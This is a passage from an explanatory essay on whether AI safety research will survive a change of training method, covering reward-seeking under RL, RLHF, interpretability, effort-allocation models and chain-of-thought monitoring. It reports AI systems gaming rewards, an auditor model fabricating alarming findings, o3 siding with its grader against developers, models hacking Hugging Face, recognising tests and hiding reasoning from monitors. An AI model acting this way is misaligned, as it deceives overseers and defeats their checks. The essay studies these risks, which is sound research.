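Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability, and Cov(w, z) is their covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability. In an invented example, half of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader. Training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The average of w is 1 and the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%. The trait spread because it occurred in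 successful answers, although it was not part of the reward. In language models trained with GRPO, estimates from the equation closely followed the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, breaks down the change in a trait's frequency into separate training pressures, so that developers can find and remove the one responsible. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research also worked on it.

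The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. A trick that works in only one of 100 training environments is reinforced in one hundredth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it was rare at the start. If this hypothesis is right, the traditional remedy of training on more varied cases to correct a badly learned goal could backfire. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker will score well on those cases too.

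Simple reward hacking also persists, ten years after the boat example. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, alignment researchers Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then for finding a behaviour they had planted. The model hacked both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established. It did better with their third reward, which relied on a judge comparing two investigations of the same model, and when half of the training cases had nothing to find.

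### Human feedback

RLHF began as a response to the same problem. In 2017 experiments with simulated robots, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team taught one robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. They assumed that people can recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a formula for it, and that a learned reward can stand in for their judgement.

RLHF moved from simulated robots to language models with few changes in principle. Later, DPO kept its human comparisons, and RL for reasoning kept much of its training machinery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLHF as the precursor of RL for reasoning. *Lecture 10*, which accompanies the book, traces the code for the penalty for drifting from the original model. OpenAI's 2019 program adjusted the strength of this penalty during training. A later open-source package copied the adjustment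 but has since deleted it, and another current package uses a fixed strength of 0.05.

RLHF is the clearest case of safety research that became standard practice, though safety was probably not the main reason. It made models more useful, which gave companies a commercial reason to pay for it. Its success also helped turn language models into products and drew more money into building stronger ones. RLHF only partly solved the problem it was meant for, because people can approve of wrong answers, and a model trained to get approval may learn to produce them.

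### Interpretability, from images to language

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. Around 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied image classification networks and found groups of connected units with understandable functions, which they called circuits. One circuit combined detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies into a detector for cars. The researchers assumed that trained networks contain parts that people can inspect and understand.

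When transformers for text became the leading systems, some of the tools for studying image networks stopped working well. One tool finds what a unit responds to by gradually altering a picture until the unit responds strongly, but a word can't be altered gradually. Transformers also have attention, a mechanism for moving information between positions in a text, which the image networks lacked. John Wentworth, who works on theories of agency, wrote in 2022 that Olah's team had restarted from roughly zero. A reader replied that the team had made fast progress on transformers, probably because its skills and the idea of circuits had carried over. Both can be right, since Wentworth was considering the detailed findings and the reader was considering the way of working.

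Researchers now disagree about superposition, an idea with a similar history. It is the hypothesis that a network packs several unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and it motivated sparse autoencoders, extra networks that try to separate those concepts. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original circuits research, now argues that this packing is uncommon. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), he examined the language model Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90% of its neurons had one main function, while only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. Africa calls the conclusion a working hypothesis. If it holds up, much of the work on separating concepts was less necessary than it seemed, and the older practice of studying single neurons was sounder.

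Interpretability tools have become useful for studying reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during RL. The monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Reading the model's text could not have revealed this effect, and such tools will matter more if models write out less of their reasoning.

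### The case that little will transfer

In 2022, Wentworth advised looking for principles simple and general enough to outlast the current technology. He expected the next big change in AI within five years and thought that work closely fitted to current systems would soon be discarded. His example of a lasting principle was Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. Noether proved it for classical physics, but the principle still held in quantum mechanics, where her proof did not apply.

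Reward misspecification fits Wentworth's advice well. The principle that an optimised score diverges from the goal behind it has outlasted the boat-racing example, the gridworlds and most of the proposed remedies. Idealised-agent theory fits less well because, although very general, it has so far had little practical use. RLHF does not fit at all. Its pairwise comparisons and drift penalty are engineering devices that survived because they were easy to combine with later methods. Critics of Wentworth's view have argued that many fields advance this way, through small improvements that work together. His advice is also hard to follow in advance, since he recommends mostly trusting one's instincts about what will last, and researchers' instincts about the future of AI have a mixed record.

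Thane Ruthenis went further in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). He accepted the evidence that language models were safe but thought this was because they couldn't plan towards goals, which would also keep them from making great discoveries. Anyone who removed this limit, perhaps through a change that looked minor, would also remove the reason the models were safe, while everyone went on believing they were safe.

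Ruthenis's forecast of what language models would be unable to do has held up poorly, since a reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. There is more support for his warning about unnoticed changes. RL on reasoning looked like one more stage of post-training, but at least in the o3 run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against the developers. Meinke thinks that reward-seeking explains why OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, since training had presumably never rewarded that act. These findings also count against the title of Ruthenis's essay, because they came from experiments on language models and bear directly on the kind of goal-directed behaviour he was worried about. A reviewer of the essay similarly objected that existing AI provides relevant evidence as long as researchers interpret it through a theory and don't simply extend a trend.

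Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn somewhat as brains do, expects the most dangerous systems to come from a different kind of RL. He estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a continuous path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) he gives his reasons for disagreeing:

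1. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences must have some way of finding the rare actions that succeed.
2. It could imitate people who know what to do, or it could search for actions that bring about the results it wants.
3. Language models mostly imitate, which makes them fairly humane but limits how far they can go beyond what people have written.
4. Superintelligence therefore requires search, whether in a new kind of system or in a heavily modified language model.
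5. Search for whatever achieves an objective is ruthless by default. Told that lying is bad, such a system learns that getting caught is bad.

The third step is the weakest. Readers objected that RL makes up a growing share of language model training, and that a system that starts by imitating humans might keep humane goals as it learns to search. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of AIs spend thousands of years in a sealed box. To make discoveries as humanity did, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks only success in achieving goals could guide that choice for so long, and that the influence of the human text they started from would gradually fade. Nobody can run this experiment, and the evidence on whether RL gives language models new abilities is mixed.

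If Byrnes is right, idealised-agent theory and work on reward misspecification would become more important, because both concern systems that search for ways to achieve an objective. RLHF would offer less, since it works mainly by choosing among things a model has already learned from people. Byrnes supports his claim that systems that search in this way are ruthless with the experience of people who built RL agents in the 2010s, the boat's generation. His argument therefore also depends on lessons transferring from past systems to future ones, and he disputes only which past systems are a good guide.

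### The case that much will transfer

A 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, takes the opposite side without assuming that language models will lead to the most powerful AI. It considers several alternatives, including systems that learn mainly by updating a memory and systems that become goal-directed before they know much about the world, and argues that safety research on language models could help with these in two ways.

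Some safety research would apply directly to systems built with a new method. Tests of behaviour alone do not depend on a system's internals. Researchers could repeat many experiments on any AI they can train, such as giving it a secret goal and seeing whether investigators can find it. Some interpretability methods could also carry over, because any general system needs only a small part of its knowledge at one time, and different systems that learn about the same world may represent it in similar ways.

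Trustworthy language models could also help indirectly, by monitoring the new systems, assisting with the research and helping to build their successors. Earlier changes of method offer no precedent, because in 2017 there was no capable AI to help researchers move from gridworlds to language. Rosu and Wang's work gives some support, since their small model eventually matched a much larger one at investigating other models. But the small model first learned to fake its findings, and having an assistant that did this undetected would be worse than having no assistant.

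The four agendas most strongly support the claim about experimental designs. The gridworlds' hidden performance score, the comparison of two outputs, and the method of planting a flaw and then looking for it all work on systems their inventors never saw. Højmark and colleagues' test is partly tied to a method, because it changes beliefs through written documents and so needs a model that learns from text. But the underlying idea, to swap what two parties want and see whose side the system takes, needs only some way to change what the system expects.

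The evidence on evaluations is less encouraging. A developer can run an old test on a new system and get a score that no longer means the same thing. Current models, unlike gridworld agents, can often tell that they are being tested, so Højmark and colleagues had to design their test to account for the possibility that the model would recognise it and act accordingly. The essay itself raises this problem, along with the possibility that new systems will generalise differently. For example, a questionnaire that reliably identifies flattery in language models might predict nothing about another kind of AI.

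That objection already applies to differences between language models. RL on checkable answers made o3 side with its grader, but the same test found no such effect in Olmo 3. A finding about one model may not hold for another built by broadly the same method, so researchers have little reason to trust it across a larger change. But a course project was enough to discover this, because the procedure had been published and Olmo's developers had released the checkpoints.

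The two sides also have different systems in mind. The essay assumes that the new AIs will be at most moderately superhuman and that developers can train them to do specific things. Byrnes and Ruthenis are mainly worried about systems that are far more capable than people and may hide their intentions. The four histories are better evidence about the first kind, since no one has yet tested an agenda on the second. The histories also omit agendas that disappeared, which makes safety research look more durable than it has been.

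## How safety researchers can hedge against a change of method

Safety researchers must choose projects before they know which training method will be adopted next. They can hedge by spending some effort on methods they consider less likely, or on work that does not depend on the method. How much to hedge depends on how likely a change is, how quickly returns diminish on extra work on one topic, and how much of the work would be useful whichever method is adopted.

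### An illustrative allocation

Suppose developers will build the most dangerous AI systems with either method A (probability 0.7) or method B (probability 0.3), and that safety work on a method helps only if developers use it. Suppose also that the benefit grows with the square root of the effort, so it takes four times as much work to double the benefit. If a and b are the shares of effort, which add up to 1, the expected benefit is

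0.7√a + 0.3√b

At the best split, an extra hour is worth the same on both methods. Its value is proportional to 0.7/√a on A and 0.3/√b on B, and these are equal when

a/b = (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4

This gives about 84% of the effort to A and 16% to B. The expected benefit is 0.76, compared with 0.70 if everybody works on A and 0.71 if the field divides its effort equally.

Including general work, which would yield 0.5 under either method if it received all the effort, adds a term 0.5√g to the expected benefit, where g is the share for general work. The best shares are then proportional to the squares of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, or about 59% for A, 11% for B and 30% for general work.

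These results depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish:

| How benefit grows with effort | A, B | A, B, general work |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Square root | 84%, 16% | 59%, 11%, 30% |
| Logarithm | 70%, 30% | 47%, 20%, 33% |

With logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds the same benefit, and the best split between A and B matches their probabilities. But under a pure logarithm, doing no work on B is infinitely bad, so hedging is always best. A more realistic formula is ln(1 + a/s), where a is the effort spent on an option and s is the effort at which an extra hour is worth half as much as the first. If A has a 70% probability and s is 10% of the budget, the best split is 74% to 26%. If s is 75% of the budget or more, everything should go to A. Because s is a larger share of a small team's budget, a small team is usually right to specialise,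 while a large field should spread its effort.

The example also assumes that researchers know what B is. If the 0.3 probability is instead split equally among three methods, then with square-root returns the three together get only 4% of the effort, and general work gets 32%. Preparing for particular successors is worth little when nobody can say what would replace A.

### Individual choices and the spread of the field

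Philosophers of science have studied the same problem. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined the chemists of 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's rival theory. An experiment at noon shifts the probabilities slightly, to 0.49 for phlogiston and 0.51 for Lavoisier's theory. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the whole profession switches as soon as it hears the result. The LessWrong essay *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* explains that each chemist would be rational to believe the better-supported theory, but that how the community should divide its work is a separate question. In the square-root model, a theory whose probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51 should gain only four percentage points of the effort.

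A safety researcher can therefore think A is more likely than B and still have good reason to work on B. If 95% of the field's effort already goes to A, an extra hour on B is worth about 1.9 times as much as an extra hour on A.

Kitcher and Michael Strevens also modelled how scientists who want credit for discoveries might divide up the work without anyone directing them. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg object, on a project page titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the models behave quite differently. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's argument for dividing the work. These disputes don't affect the arithmetic of diminishing returns, but they are a reason to doubt that a field will divide its work well without direction.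 Safety researchers also have a weak incentive to hedge, because few people get credit for preparing for a method that is never adopted.

Arb Research's review of technical safety work from December 2024 to November 2025 gives a rough picture of how that work is actually spread across research areas. It lists about 770 outputs, mostly papers and posts, under its research agendas. Of these, 202 are on interpretability, 183 on evaluations, 65 on theory and 13 on "safety by construction", which seeks assurance from a system's design. Theory and safety by construction together make up about 10%. Arb Research also estimates that companies employ the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people to improve current models through post-training.

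In the square-root model, a 10% share for general work would be right if general work were worth about 0.25, half the value assumed above. This comparison is loose because outputs are a poor measure of effort, one piece of work can appear under several agendas, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Some theory also concerns particular kinds of AI, and some evaluations would work on any system. Still, the count suggests that the field hedges modestly at most.

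### Safeguards that fail together

Spreading effort across several techniques protects against a change of method only if the techniques would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose two safeguards each fail 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both fail exactly when a shared assumption is false, they fail together 20% of the time, and the second safeguard adds no protection.

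Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case both safeguards fail, and that their other failures are independent. For each to fail 20% of the time overall, it must fail 11% of the time when the assumption is true. The chance that both fail is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11² ≈ 11%

A third safeguard of the same kind would only reduce this to about 10%. A safeguard that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to less than 6%.

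Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied this reasoning to seven techniques. For each, they judged whether any of seven conditions could make it fail:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the technique's cost
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude with one another
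- training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave broadly
- checking work is not much easier than doing it
- good behaviour in training generalises in dangerous ways

| Technique | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|
| RLHF | 5 |
| Feedback from an AI that follows written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate between two AIs before a human judge | 5–6 |
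| Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts | 2 |
| Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1–3 |
| Iterated amplification, in which people split tasks among AI helpers and train on the results | 2–4 |

The ranges reflect cases that Dung and Mai consider unclear, or where their table and text are inconsistent. The first three techniques are cheap to add to current training, and they share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai think this is partly because all three depend on pretraining followed by fine-tuning and RLHF. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of the shared problems but cost more, so companies have less reason to adopt them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other because only dangerous generalisation could make both fail, but nobody has shown that they work together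 in a leading model.

The comparison rests on two researchers' judgement, and they call it exploratory. It also omits the condition that developers stop training models in the way a technique requires. Adding that condition would probably make the techniques that require few resources look even more alike.

### Betting on the current approach

Google DeepMind has published the assumptions behind its safety plan. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, make five:

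1. Developers will continue to build leading systems within the current paradigm, or general approach.
2. AI abilities will not stop improving when they reach human level.
3. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 or earlier is plausible.
4. AI that does research could make progress accelerate.
5. Abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually.

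They therefore concentrate on "anytime" measures, which a developer could quickly apply to current training if necessary. They support the first assumption by arguing that compute, data and efficiency can keep growing until about 2030. They also argue that the current paradigm has a large lead in expertise and money, that its success discourages investment in rivals, and that no rival shows comparable promise. Symbolic AI had a similar lead in money and authority around 1970, and it stayed dominant for many years but eventually lost that position. Such advantages may therefore be a fair guide to the next five years but a poor one to the next thirty.

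Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if they were wrong and progress stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but so would the danger it addresses. If a new paradigm took over instead, many of their plans would no longer fit and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. They also support slower research, such as the theory of agents, the science of deep learning and formal methods, but do not include it in their plan.

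Their definition of the current paradigm covers anything that uses large amounts of computing power for learning and search, together with more efficient algorithms. RLHF, reasoning models and even models that reason without text all fit. This breadth makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also means the assumption gives less protection. For example, GPT-6 Astra fits the definition, yet it weakened the case for reading a model's reasoning.

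Shah and colleagues' plan postpones work on goal drift, in which an AI's goals change through what it learns while running, because they thought the reasoning this requires might not arise without significant changes to model design. They advise watching for such abilities, so even researchers who deliberately plan around the present approach need a way to notice when to revise their plans.

### How likely is a new paradigm?

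Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the chance of a new paradigm within three to five years at 25%. Lindy's law gives three years when applied to the transformer and five when applied to deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

The law can be derived from a single assumption. Suppose a method is a years old and people are looking at it at a random moment in its total life of L years. The fraction of its life that has passed, a/L, is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The method survives at least t more years if L is at least a + t, which means that the fraction is at most a/(a + t). The probability of survival is therefore

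a/(a + t)

A 25% chance of replacement means a 75% chance of survival, which gives t = a/3, so Alexander's arithmetic is right. But his list of landmarks also includes RLHF chatbots in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024, and starting from those gives very different answers:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Time to a 25% chance of change | Chance of change within 3 years | Best share for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
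| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16% | 3% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 25% | 10% |
| RLHF chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 1.3 years | 43% | 36% |
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 60% | 69% |

The last column uses the square-root model without general work and sets B's probability to the three-year chance. Which row applies depends partly on the safety agenda. Research that needs only networks trained by gradient descent can use the first row, while research that depends on written reasoning is more exposed to a change of method.

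The law has two faults more serious than its sensitivity to the starting date. First, it applies only if people ask about a method's future at random moments, and they don't. They may ask because the method has just succeeded or seems to be failing, and either would be evidence about how long it will last. Second, the law covers only how long a method survives, and methods can change without being replaced. The landmarks of 2022 and 2024 added new training to transformers but kept the transformers, so a new landmark may leave most earlier safety work usable.

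Alexander expects change to come faster than the law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown rapidly and AI will increasingly do research itself. He also argues that laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while scaling language models still works, but would try the alternatives they already have if it stopped working. Safety researchers can therefore watch for a lasting slowdown in the returns to scaling, which would make a change more likely. They would have no such warning of a new method that proved better while the old one was still improving, as the transformer did.

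### General work as insurance

Safety work that does not depend on the training method spares researchers from guessing which method will come next. Examples include theoretical research on what it means for any agent to accept correction, security measures that treat an AI as an untrusted insider, and experimental designs that researchers could repeat on a new kind of system. Arb Research also describes an agenda called High-Actuation Spaces, whose researchers worry that probes, which read concepts from a model's internal activity, will not transfer if later AI runs on very different hardware. They want to describe an AI's goals in a way that does not depend on the hardware.

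The usual objection to work general enough to cover every method is that it may be too abstract to help with any. The theory of idealised agents has had little effect on how developers train models, though some practical ideas have transferred well. If general work is worth 0.1 instead of 0.5, its best share in the allocation model falls from 30% to less than 2%. Funders therefore need evidence that a project would still work after a change of method. One inexpensive test is to try the project's approach now on two systems that differ as much as possible, such as a text-based reasoning model and one that reasons in vectors.

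### Watching for signs and switching

Researchers can also work on the current method until the evidence changes. Schulz (2025) designed the agenda in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* with this approach in mind. It works towards a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In Schulz's version, the argument is that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning it wrote. He acknowledges that the whole agenda depends on reasoning models remaining at the frontier, and he has set up prediction markets to track this and related assumptions.

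A prediction market lets people trade on an outcome, and its price serves as a probability. In mid-December 2025, traders on the play-money site Manifold put the chance that at least one state-of-the-art (SOTA) reasoning model would use neuralese, or hidden reasoning, at 38% by January 2027 and 54% by January 2028 (*By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*). In a sister market, *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?*, the probability for January 2028 was 55%. It should not have been higher than 54%, because if all these models use neuralese, at least one does. The markets apparently had only two and seven traders, so nobody had much reason to correct the mistake. In February 2026, traders on a third Manifold market put the chance that reasoning models would disappear from the frontier by January 2027 at 17%. That market also apparently had two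 traders.

Even a busy market would have been hard to apply to Astra. Schulz's definition of neuralese requires internal activity to pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming a token. A model that repeats some layers a limited number of times may not qualify, although it can do much more reasoning without text. Schulz's definition of a reasoning model, however, includes one that reasons entirely in vectors. He made that definition broad on purpose, because he hopes that a separate model could translate such vectors into readable text. The market price would then be weak evidence of whether anyone had built a working translator.

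*AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes safety researchers using prediction markets to help choose projects for a research programme called MARS in autumn 2025. One candidate was a study of how the order of post-training stages affects whether a model hides deceptive reasoning. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, written by a forecaster once ranked first on Manifold, argues that forecasting has not proved very useful despite substantial funding. That objection applies strongly to a market with two traders, but less to direct measurements, which researchers could use even if nobody traded on them.

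Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) nine days after the first report that Astra used recurrent depth. The proposal calls for companies to disclose how much reasoning their designs allow without readable text, using opaque serial depth or an equivalent measure. Companies would report this figure for general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Outside evaluators could check the figures without seeing the design itself, by interviewing employees, with a channel for whistleblowers.

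Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability, let outside experts run their own tests, and publish a policy on how they trade monitorability against performance. Redwood Research suggests reports about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design greatly increases the depth. It also wants companies to disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to such designs. This disclosure would give earlier warning than papers or finished products, while a company can still abandon a design with little loss.

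The proposal has weaknesses that its designers partly acknowledge. Companies would have to reveal some trade secrets. Depth is also an incomplete measure, because AI agents could add little depth while exchanging internal data that people cannot read. And the measures track only one kind of change, so they could miss a new method that kept written reasoning but gave models different motives.

In the paper-count test, about 27% of the flagged topics went on to surge. If alarms about training methods were equally reliable, acting on them would be worthwhile only if a correct switch gained at least 2.7 times as much as a needless switch lost. Researchers would lose less from a false alarm if they ran a small pilot project first and moved more people only after other evidence supported the switch.

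### Influencing which methods developers adopt

Safety researchers can also try to change the probabilities. In the allocation model without general work, raising A's probability from 70% to 80% raises the expected benefit from 0.76 to 0.82. This increase is about as large as the field's gain from hedging, and it is larger if A is also easier to make safe than B.

One way to hedge is to make the safer method more efficient or more capable. Schulz proposes a technique called trusted KV caching to stop RL from giving a model's text private meanings. When a transformer generates a token, it uses numbers stored for the earlier tokens. A frozen copy of the model from before RL would compute those numbers. The trained model would still generate the text, but it could not pass hidden reasoning to itself through the stored numbers. The frozen copy needs extra computing power, but it can run in parallel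 without slowing the model. Schulz expects the technique to make encoded reasoning harder but not impossible.

Another way to hedge is to change what companies are willing or allowed to build. Governments could restrict designs that are hard to monitor, and Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue safer designs that companies find too expensive. Competition is the main obstacle. A reader of *13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs* predicts that if hidden reasoning makes models meaningfully more capable, every AI company will adopt it after dealing with the immediate behavioural problems. The history of RLHF partly supports this prediction, since companies had commercial reasons to adopt that method. Efforts to steer companies are therefore most likely to work when the less safe method has only a small advantage, or when a rule binds all the leading developers.

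### Short timelines, switching costs and AI researchers

Short timelines favour work on the current method. If general research takes many years to produce results, and there is only a 40% chance of having that long, its value in the model falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The best shares become 79% for A, 15% for B and 6% for general work. If B's probability also falls to 0.1 because it is less likely to arrive in time, A's share rises to 94%. This is a good argument for DeepMind's emphasis on anytime measures. It is weaker for a field whose researchers have different skills, because a theorist who moves to work on current models may contribute little.

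Switching takes time too. Suppose a new method appears three years before it becomes dangerous. A team that notices at once and needs a year to retrain has two years of useful work left. If it notices a year late, it has one. If the benefit grows with the square root of the time worked, that delay reduces it by about 29%. Laboratories already have enough computing power to scale up a new method quickly, so researchers could have much less than three years. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment techniques in reserve, such as a design for agents that would not resist shutdown, which developers could use if resistance became a serious problem. Keeping a reserve is a modest hedge, and it is useful only if a few people maintain the techniques and test them on new models.

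AI systems that do safety research could make switching methods much easier. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in safety research to keep up with progress. If trustworthy current models could help study a new method, safety work on A would also be useful under B. If half of its benefit carried over, the best split between A and B would move from 84–16 to 89–11, so relying on AI to do safety research strengthens the case for making today's systems safe.

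Using AI models to do safety research also creates a new shared assumption. If one model does the research on A, on B and on general safeguards, a hidden flaw in it could spoil all three. Shah and colleagues note that containing a misaligned model is easier than getting it to do its best at aligning a successor, and that people may find novel research hard to verify. They also expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at similar rates in the near term, so it may not give safety researchers any extra time. Using models from different developers would help a little, but models trained by similar methods may share the same flaw. Some of the effort saved by using AI models would therefore have to go into checking their results in ways that do not rely on the same models.
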